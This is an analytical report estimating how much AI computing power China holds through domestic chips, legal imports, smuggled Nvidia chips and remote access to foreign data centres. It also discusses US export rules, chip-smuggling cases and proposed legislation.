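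## Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggling may have brought China almost as much computing power as legal imports. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers delivered about 452,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025, and counts just over 460,000 H100e of legal imports since 2020. Smugglers favour the fastest chips, such as the H100, H200 and B200, so a fairly small number of chips provides a lot of computing power. But ChinaTalk's 90% range for the smuggled total runs from 193,500 to 1.345 million H100e.

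### How researchers estimate a hidden flow

Smugglers don't report their sales, so estimates rely on other evidence. Indictments describe chips that left the legal supply chain. Sellers inside China have to attract customers, so reporters can count the sellers and ask how much they sell. Trade records can show that a company imported more chips than inspectors find in its data centres. Epoch AI estimated smuggled memory from a similar anomaly, unusually high revenue at two distributors.

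Researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate a total from these traces. They give each unknown, such as the number of sellers, a range of likely values. A computer picks a value for each unknown at random, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The simulation adds no evidence, so a poor guess about one input carries through to the total.

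The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has raised its estimates as evidence has accumulated. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025), with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000, according to ChinaTalk.

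The CNAS approach multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses it with similar ranges, which allow a rough reconstruction for 2024. Because the ranges are wide, the middle values here are geometric means.

- Between 38 and 150 sellers were active, with a middle value of about 75. The *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 and the *New York Times* nearly 100.
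- Each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a middle value of about 1,560.
- Multiplying the middle values gives about 118,000 chips.
- Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 144,000.

Multiplying the low ends of the first two ranges gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Most of that spread comes from the range for sales per seller, whose high end is 59 times its low end.

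Epoch AI also estimates the flow by counting chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. The cases it lists total about 282,000 H100e. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and many other cases have surely gone undetected. The figure in the table is half of the listed computing power, the portion assumed to have arrived, divided by the share of smuggling that investigators detect.

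| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 176,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 10% | 1.41 million |

These results are close to Epoch AI's own figures for this method, a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate affects the estimate most, and nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI bases its middle value of 25% partly on its estimates of the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

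### How the estimates compare

The next table gives medians in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure from chips.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses the CNAS estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | | 452,000 (193,500–1.345 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

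Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 54% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 30% higher in number of chips. The rest of the difference comes from the mix of chip models, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled that year were B200s or B300s. ChinaTalk also counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100, although CNAS assumed about a third were the much slower A100. Correcting for that would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e.

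The uncertainty ranges for both published totals are misleading. ChinaTalk adds the low ends of its estimates for the two years to get the low end of its total, and does the same with the high ends. The total would reach either end only if both years were at the same extreme, so the range is probably too wide. Epoch AI averages random draws from its two methods, which narrows the range and, as it acknowledges, raises the median.

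The rough agreement between the estimates is also weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrows many of its assumptions about sellers. None of the three estimates covers 2026.

### How one case moved the median

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme worth about $2.5 billion (ChinaTalk says $2.6 billion). After the charges became public, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound on smuggling in its simulation, and its median estimate for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

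The increase of 72,000 H100e is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole scheme, 141,000 H100e. Adding only part of the total is reasonable because the earlier median already allowed for undiscovered smuggling. Some of the servers also belong in the 2024 count, since the alleged purchases took place in both years.

The same news could have had a much larger effect under Epoch AI's case-counting method. At a fixed detection rate of 25%, each discovered chip represents four smuggled chips. Even if only half of the Supermicro chips reached China, the case would add about 280,000 H100e to the estimate. But such a large discovery could also mean that investigators catch more than a quarter of smuggling, which would reduce the multiplier. The analyst has to choose between these readings, and that choice can change the estimate more than the case itself does.

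### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The Supermicro defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, its general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to send servers with restricted H200 and B200 chips to Chinese buyers through a company in South-East Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that Chang was a fugitive and that prosecutors had not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

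Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is now due in March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

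The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that the South-East Asian company bought. Prosecutors say about $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Converge Digest. That is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e, at Epoch AI's average price and speed per chip. The indictment also alleges that most of the company's servers ended up in China, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the servers that reached China.

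Epoch AI's list, published in April 2026, mixes indictments with press investigations.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro defendants | about 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one trial pending, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Under US investigation; denies wrongdoing |
| Aperia, ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor and one individual | about 17,600 | 17,300 | Listed as allegations |
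| Five people described by reporters | about 9,300 | 9,200 | Press reports |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the computing power, and no court has established the number of chips in either case. Hao Global, whose chips make up 0.6% of the total, is the only entry for which Epoch AI cites a plea deal as evidence that the chips reached China.

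The Megaspeed figure is based on a gap of about 50,000 GPUs. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing GPUs could be in China, in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI's simulation allows for the possibility that none reached China.

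The *Financial Times* found that sellers in China handled more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. Many of the chips were in Supermicro servers, so adding them to the indictment's figure could count some chips twice.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were being diverted to China, but on 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

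Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres or cloud companies (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Nvidia's own sales records would therefore not show where every chip went. The Supermicro charges, which concern servers sold by a computer maker, are consistent with this account.

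Huang did not accept that Nvidia had broken the rules. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. But he told senators that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, and Nvidia did not stop selling to it until June 2025. Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes.

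Huang's testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had strong reasons to deny it, but he gave no estimate of its scale. When House investigators questioned him in private two days earlier, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the investigators' summary, as reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

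### Location verification

Location verification would let a chipmaker or regulator check that an exported chip is still where the buyer said it would be. In the most demanding version, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would show that the chip was not in China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. A slower reply would prove little, because networks add delays.

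The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that lets the Commerce Department choose between location signals and weaker methods such as periodic inspections, and gives it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any inspections would need to be random or at very short notice, because operators could otherwise prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection is practical rather than legal.

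The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence that it says helps detect smuggling.

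Location verification was still not law in early December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, that the text includes chip-tracking requirements, and that the House could vote on the bill that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the requirements have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the text.

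The requirement in the March version applies to chips when someone exports or transfers them, so it would do little about chips already in China. It could improve future estimates, because records of missing chips would replace some guesswork about detection rates. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* instead proposes shipping controls, with certified distributors, approved transport companies and digital delivery records.

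### Use in large clusters

A smuggled chip has the same rated speed as a legal one, but Nvidia would not repair it. ChinaTalk therefore doubts that all smuggled computing power is usable in large clusters, though it considers the question open because other engineers may be able to fix Nvidia's hardware.

Repairs matter more as a cluster grows. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a group of 100 would have a failure about every 18 days, while a cluster of 10,000 would have five or six a day. One failure can stop an entire training run. An operator without Nvidia's support would need its own repair staff and spare parts, which it might have to take from other smuggled machines. Inference is easier because many models fit on a single eight-chip server, and the other servers keep working when one fails.

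Sellers' accounts also suggest that many of the chips end up in small groups. One told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The Supermicro allegations suggest much larger deliveries. About 16,000 chips allegedly went to China within a few weeks, which would be enough for a large cluster if one buyer received them all.

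## Estimating computing owned or rented abroad

Chinese firms can use Nvidia's fastest chips without bringing them into China, by remotely using machines in other countries. ChinaTalk's median estimate of this remote access is about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is higher than its estimates for legal imports and smuggled chips combined (about 915,000 H100e). Renting chips abroad needed no US licence until November 2026.

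### Which arrangements were legal, and when

A Chinese firm that wants computing abroad can buy chips and install them in its own data centre. It can also have another company buy the chips and build a site where the Chinese firm is the only large tenant. Or it can rent machines from a cloud company with many customers.

US export rules control the sale and movement of chips, so for years the legal position depended on who owned the chips. Under the October 2022 rule, a Chinese company could generally still buy controlled chips for a site in a country such as Malaysia. A wider licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies took effect on 17 November 2023, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

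Renting remained legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not regard it as an export. The bureau advised in January 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company that legally owned H100s could therefore rent them to ByteDance.

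| Arrangement | Chip owner | Before 17 November 2023 | Until 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre abroad | Chinese firm | Generally legal | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Dedicated site | Another company | Generally legal | Generally treated as legal, now disputed | Licence needed above a size limit |
| Cloud rental | Cloud company | Legal | Legal | Licence needed above a size limit |

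The table applies to controlled chips. Weaker ones, such as the H20 before April 2025, needed no licence in any of these arrangements.

The dispute arises because the November 2026 rule also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about whether earlier deployments for Chinese users were legal. Dedicated sites probably face the most legal risk. If a company bought thousands of chips only because one Chinese firm had agreed to use them all, a regulator could argue that the tenant was the real buyer and that such sales have needed a licence since 2023.

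### The documented sites

Most of the known capacity is in South-East Asia. The largest site appears to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where ByteDance works with the American cloud company Oracle. According to one forecast that draws on SemiAnalysis, the two companies' largest cluster in the region would reach the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia B300s by summer 2026. That would be about 568,000 H100e, seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus.

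ByteDance also has an arrangement with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that Aolani planned to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for ByteDance. At 2.28 H100e each, they would provide about 82,000 H100e, almost the same as Horinger.

The case of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is much smaller but better documented. The newspaper reported in November 2025 that the company was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Jakarta, Indonesia, through the local telecom company Indosat. ChinaTalk treats the chip count as confirmed and gives the site a narrow range in its simulation.

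Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under investigation for smuggling, provides computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Only the equipment that Nvidia found at its sites, equal to about 86,000 GPUs, counts as remote access, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate already includes the missing machines.

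| Operator and place | Chinese user | Chips | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Johor | ByteDance | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 568,000 | Forecast for summer 2026 |
| Megaspeed, South-East Asia | Several companies | about 86,000 | about 191,000 | Nvidia's inspections |
| Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | ByteDance | about 36,000 | 82,000 | Reported plan |
| Indosat, Jakarta | INF Tech | about 2,300 | 5,200 | Press report |

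The Megaspeed row assumes that the missing chips were as fast on average as the ones Nvidia found. The four rows add up to about 846,000 H100e, but two thirds of that is the Oracle forecast. Some of Megaspeed's machines may also serve customers from other countries.

Alibaba and Tencent also have projects across South-East Asia, but there is no reliable count of their chips, so ChinaTalk gives a range for each company. In November 2026, executives at both firms blamed weaker plans on tighter access to computing. Their comments suggest that overseas capacity matters to the firms, but can't be used to estimate the number of chips.

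### How ChinaTalk reaches 1,026,000 H100e

ChinaTalk uses the same kind of Monte Carlo simulation as for smuggling:

- It gives each known project of a Chinese firm abroad a range of possible computing power. The Johor cluster has the largest effect on the result.
- It adds ranges for Chinese use of American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports.
- It multiplies the total to allow for sites and rentals that nobody has discovered.

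The estimate depends as much on the multiplier as on the total for the known sites. Suppose, for illustration, that the known sites came to 684,000 H100e. A multiplier of 1.5 would give ChinaTalk's median of 1,026,000, while 1.25 would give 855,000 and 2 would give almost 1.4 million. Evidence from the known sites can't determine the right multiplier. ChinaTalk has heard many accounts of Chinese customers approaching "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, but doesn't know how many accepted. It also asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

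The estimate measures the computing Chinese firms could use, which may exceed what they actually use. A dedicated site serves its tenant all the time, but a chip in an ordinary cloud may be rented to a Chinese customer one day and an American one the next. Counting that chip in full for China overstates China's share.

Some chips could also be counted in two categories. Beijing reportedly wanted firms to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland. If ByteDance runs such chips in Malaysia, they count toward both Nvidia's licensed sales and ByteDance's overseas capacity.

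A separate analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the total between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower bound comes from reported deals, and the upper bound is the world's rentable computing minus what American AI laboratories rent. According to the analysis, the true figure is likely near the lower bound if the reports of those deals are accurate. The lower bound is within ChinaTalk's range but 35% below its median. The upper bound mainly shows that the cloud industry could supply far more than reporters have found.

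### The forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027

In October 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that China's remote access to computing abroad would grow from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026) attributes the forecast to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity, and projected that the total would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e. Remote access would account for 43% of that growth.

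The 1 million figure for 2026 is almost the same as ChinaTalk's, but Avdeev's account doesn't explain how the institute estimated the cloud portion. The two figures may share sources, so the match only weakly confirms the estimate.

The forecast for 2027 depends on continued access to American chips. The institute expected US designs to provide about 65% of the total, or 5.7 million H100e. If all 2.8 million H100e of remote capacity uses American chips, about 2.9 million H100e would have to be inside China, roughly three times ChinaTalk's combined count of legal imports and smuggled chips. Three weeks after the newspaper's report, Washington restricted remote access and Nvidia stopped its licensed H200 shipments. The remote-capacity figure is now better read as an estimate of what might have happened under the old rules.

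### What chips abroad can and cannot do

Delays over long distances are unlikely to prevent Chinese firms from using overseas chips for large-scale training, because the chips exchange data mainly with one another, inside the same site. The engineers in China only have to send the training data, start the run, check on it and collect the finished model. A ChinaTalk article suggests that the delays probably do prevent such training, but a reader correctly disputed this in a comment on the article.

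Those transfers take little time compared with a training run of several weeks. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on 35 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about 31 hours. The finished model, with 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each, would take about 43 minutes to send back. Distance would become a serious problem only if a firm tried to split one training run between Malaysia and China.

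Delay is a minor problem for inference as well. A signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Beijing to Johor and back, and longer on real routes. DeepSeek's software takes a median of 277 milliseconds to begin an answer on domestic chips, so few users would notice the extra delay.

Chinese rules on sending data abroad are a bigger obstacle, as the same reader argued. A company can train on public web pages in Malaysia, but conversations with its Chinese users, which are useful for post-training, are harder to export. Running inference abroad for those users also means sending their questions out of the country. Overseas sites are therefore best suited to training on public data and serving customers outside China.

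Cost matters more for permanent use than for a single training run. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. A run the size of LongCat-2.0's would take about 7 million chip-hours at 40% of rated speed and cost about $18 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Renting the equivalent of the planned Aolani site for a year would cost about $1.8 billion. Renting one chip continuously for 16 months would cost about $30,000, the H200 purchase price assumed earlier. This comparison overstates the saving from owning, because rent also covers servers, power and buildings. Even so, a firm with steady demand has good reason to buy.

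Access can also end suddenly, because a change in US rules may force the owner of chips in Johor to disconnect its Chinese customers, while chips already in Shanghai would keep running. A firm that trains its models abroad can limit the damage by keeping copies in China, but a product that depends on foreign machines every day is more exposed.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

The rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 did not change the basic requirement for Chinese-owned companies that buy chips for their own sites abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that such purchases already needed a licence and calls the new control "a logical extension".

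The main change affects data centres owned by other companies. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips to such a data centre if it knows the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 H100s. That limit equals about 333 B200s, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A training run the size of LongCat-2.0's would take more than a year on 758 H100s, so the limit is high enough for small customers but too low for training large models. INF Tech's reported allotment is about seven times the limit.

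If an operator links data centres so that they share work, the rule counts them together, Morrison Foerster explains, so the operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading chips over several buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use. A company that bought chips for Malaysian customers and later decides to rent them to Alibaba may then need a licence.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that don't obtain one "face future export restrictions". This threat is strong for an operator such as Oracle, which needs new chips every year, but weaker for a small company that already has all the chips it wants. The bureau will review applications case by case, so some of this capacity may remain available. An estimate of China's computing power in early December should still include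 this capacity.

The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. ByteDance could benefit, because TikTok relies on such a system. The exemption makes enforcement harder, since a company can switch the same accelerators from recommending videos to training a language model.

Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports, but the separate limit on serving Chinese firms still applies to them. Oracle could therefore ship chips to Johor for its own business without a licence, but would need one for a large ByteDance cluster.

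The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, none of which occurs when an American cloud company buys and uses a chip at home. Wiley says the rule narrows the old position on remote computing but does not completely overturn it.

### The Remote Access Security Act and customer checks

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to remote access, including access to chips that never leave the United States. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025, and the House has passed it. The Senate had not passed it by 4 December 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among the legislation still to come. The new rule already does part of what the bill was meant to do, but a later administration could withdraw a rule more easily than Congress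 could repeal a law.

Any limit on renting depends on knowing who the customer is. The Biden administration proposed a "know your customer" requirement for cloud companies in January 2024, and ChinaTalk says implementing it would greatly improve estimates of Chinese use. The November rule partly does this abroad by requiring data centres to check their customers' direct and indirect owners, which matters because a Chinese firm could rent through a subsidiary or a reseller.

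In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a lighter proposal, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports could help investigators find individual cases, but they would not provide a national total, because the companies with the most Chinese business would have the least reason to file them.

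### Whether to close the route

Supporters of the restrictions argue that a ban on selling chips makes little sense if the same buyer can rent them. Gottheimer described this as "simply renting what they can't buy". The bureau adds that Chinese firms could use rented chips to train models for cyber-espionage or weapons development. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), committee chairman Moolenaar said the rule would help protect America's lead in AI.

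If ChinaTalk's median is right, remote access gives Chinese firms more computing power than Huawei will produce in all of 2026. This is also the kind of computing power they find hardest to get at home, because domestic chips are weakest at training. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bureau began mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips abroad in August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

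The first argument for leaving the route open is that closing it would reduce sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year by $44–62 billion, Technopolis News reports. If a B300 with its networking costs $50,000, the lost revenue equals 0.9–1.2 million chips, or 2.0–2.8 million H100e. The Institute for Progress had expected China's remote access to grow by only 1.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. Either Jefferies expected more Chinese demand, or its forecast includes customers in South-East Asia who have no Chinese business but would now wait for licences or buy from someone else.

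The rule could also push overseas data centres towards Nvidia's rivals, according to Technopolis News. Huawei cannot supply them soon, because it does not have enough chips even for China. If its supply improves, a foreign operator that has built its business around Chinese tenants would have a strong incentive to switch.

Renting also leaves the United States with more control than selling. The chips stay outside China, where their owner can see who uses them and cut off a customer. Without legal rentals, some firms would turn to smuggled chips, which nobody outside China can monitor or switch off. This is a good argument for licensed, supervised rental, but not for the old system, in which even the US government had little idea who was using the machines.

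Washington has not settled on either approach. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that the government was reopening H200 sales to China just as Congress was becoming more interested in restricting remote access. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a middle path between strict enforcement and deal-making with Beijing most likely. How much overseas capacity Chinese firms keep in 2027 will then depend largely on how many licences the bureau grants after the February deadline.

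## Adding the sources together and comparing with the United States

ChinaTalk's four estimates add up to about 2.84 million H100e for spring 2026. The first three rows of the table cover chips inside China, and the fourth covers chips elsewhere that Chinese firms can use.

| Source | H100e | Share of total | Share without remote access | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 32% | 50% | 560,000–1.1 million |
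| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% | 25% | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | 25% | 193,500–1.345 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 36% | | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.84 million | | | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without remote access, the total is 1.82 million. That figure better reflects what China would keep if Washington cut off every foreign data centre, while 2.84 million better reflects what Chinese developers can use today. The difference matters most for training, because the fast Nvidia chips best suited to it (smuggled chips, H800s and most of the machines abroad) total about 1.6 million H100e, nearly two thirds of which is outside China.

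### Errors in the sum

ChinaTalk's range for the total roughly runs from the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) to the sum of the four high ends (4.8 million). The true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they would partly cancel. A common approximation for this case is to square the distance from each estimate to the end of its range, add the four squares and take the square root, which gives a narrower range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

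The errors are partly related, though, because the estimates for smuggling and remote access both rely on guesses about how much activity reporters have missed. If one is too low, the other probably is too. Some errors would not change the total. For example, if the GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites turned out to be serving Chinese customers in Malaysia, up to 111,000 H100e would move from smuggled chips to remote access.

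Adding the sources' medians causes a smaller error by understating the total. The estimate for smuggled chips ranges from 259,000 H100e below its median to 893,000 above it, so its average is higher than its median. Accounting for such lopsided ranges would raise the central estimate of the total to about 2.9 million H100e.

ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out. But even if every A100, A800 and MI250X in China had stopped working, the total would fall by only 101,000 H100e, or less than 4%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also doesn't subtract retired chips from its world total, because sales have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of the stock.

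The risk of double counting grew in August 2026, when sizeable deliveries of licensed H200s began. As many as 50,000 of these chips may be abroad, and a careless count could include them both as legal imports and as remote access. ChinaTalk's spring total doesn't have this problem because it includes no licensed H200s.

### The demand-side estimate

Nick Corvino made a second estimate for ChinaTalk by working backwards from what Chinese AI systems do. He and Aqib Zakaria, who made the first, did not compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino's calculation has four steps:

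- Running chatbots, business services, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously.
- Chips assigned to inference are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
- Training takes 298 million H100-hours a year. Each training chip provides about 2,336 useful hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
- Together these make about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, which gives 2.8 million.

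Some of the inputs are little more than informed guesses. Corvino estimates 50,000 H100e for business services, the largest inference category, by assuming that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. He is least confident in the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. For training, he starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50% for probable underreporting.

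The last step, which assumes that 20% of the chips were in use, affects the result most. If 30% were in use, the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. Corvino based the 20% on conversations and commonly cited ranges, not on measurements.

That step also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes chips that are idle between user requests or training runs. About 271,000 are busy at an average moment: 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives only 1.36 million H100e. A total of 2.8 million would mean that fewer than 10% of the chips are in use at an average moment. If the 20% instead means the share of chips in service, then four fifths of China's computing power would be in transit, in reserve or still starting up, which is hard to believe when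 Chinese firms are short of chips.

The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million. Corvino's method does show that the total is plausible, since known uses of AI in China could occupy one to several million H100e. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the joint result as 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than either method supports.

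Corvino also projected the fleet China would need by the end of 2026. His method would give about 5 million H100e if inference doubled and about 11 million if it grew fivefold, which he says is the yearly growth in global token use. China could not have obtained 11 million in that time, so if demand did grow that fast, operators must have kept their chips much busier or produced more text with each one.

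### Comparison with the official figure

The official capacity series converts to 1.61 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 1.90 million in March 2026. ChinaTalk's comparable figure for chips inside China, 1.82 million, falls between the two.

Even so, the two figures need not match, because ChinaTalk counts chips sold, while the ministry, MIIT, counts capacity that operators report. If owners reported none of their smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's comparable figure would be 1.36 million, 28% below the March total. MIIT may also include older chips and graphics cards that ChinaTalk leaves out.

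MIIT may have widened its coverage as well. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 and 2,782 for 2028. The official figure was 1,590 at the end of 2025 and reached 2,592 by September 2026, so China had almost reached the 2028 level two years early. Construction probably did beat the forecast, but a gap this large would also be expected if MIIT had begun counting sites it used to miss.

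### What China added in 2026

From January to November 2026, China gained 0.8 to 1.1 million H100e, not counting remote access. Domestic makers supplied about 750,000 of this, and licensed H200s added about 80,000. Nobody has published an estimate of smuggling for 2026, so the low end includes none, and the high end includes smuggling at the rate ChinaTalk estimated for 2025. The official series rose by about 1.0 million H100e in the first nine months alone, near the top of this range.

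These additions count for less in training than in inference. If all 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 performed like Ascend 950DTs, they would equal 300,000 to 500,000 Nvidia B300s for inference, or 3–5% of Nvidia's output for the year, at the ratios that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated. For training, their ratios give only 150,000 to 190,000 B300s, or less than 2% of Nvidia's output. The inference figure is probably too high, because half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which have much slower memory.

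The United States has a far larger lead in new chips than in existing ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that, if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China, depending on whether one rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 8-bit or 4-bit precision.

### The total in late 2026

No published count covers early December 2026, so the table below is a new calculation that updates ChinaTalk's count with later evidence on each source.

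| Source | Spring 2026 | Late 2026, low | Late 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 1.65 million | 1.65 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 452,000 | 738,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 1,026,000 | 1.66 million |
| Total | 2.84 million | 3.7 million | 4.6 million |
| Total without remote access | 1.82 million | 2.6 million | 2.9 million |

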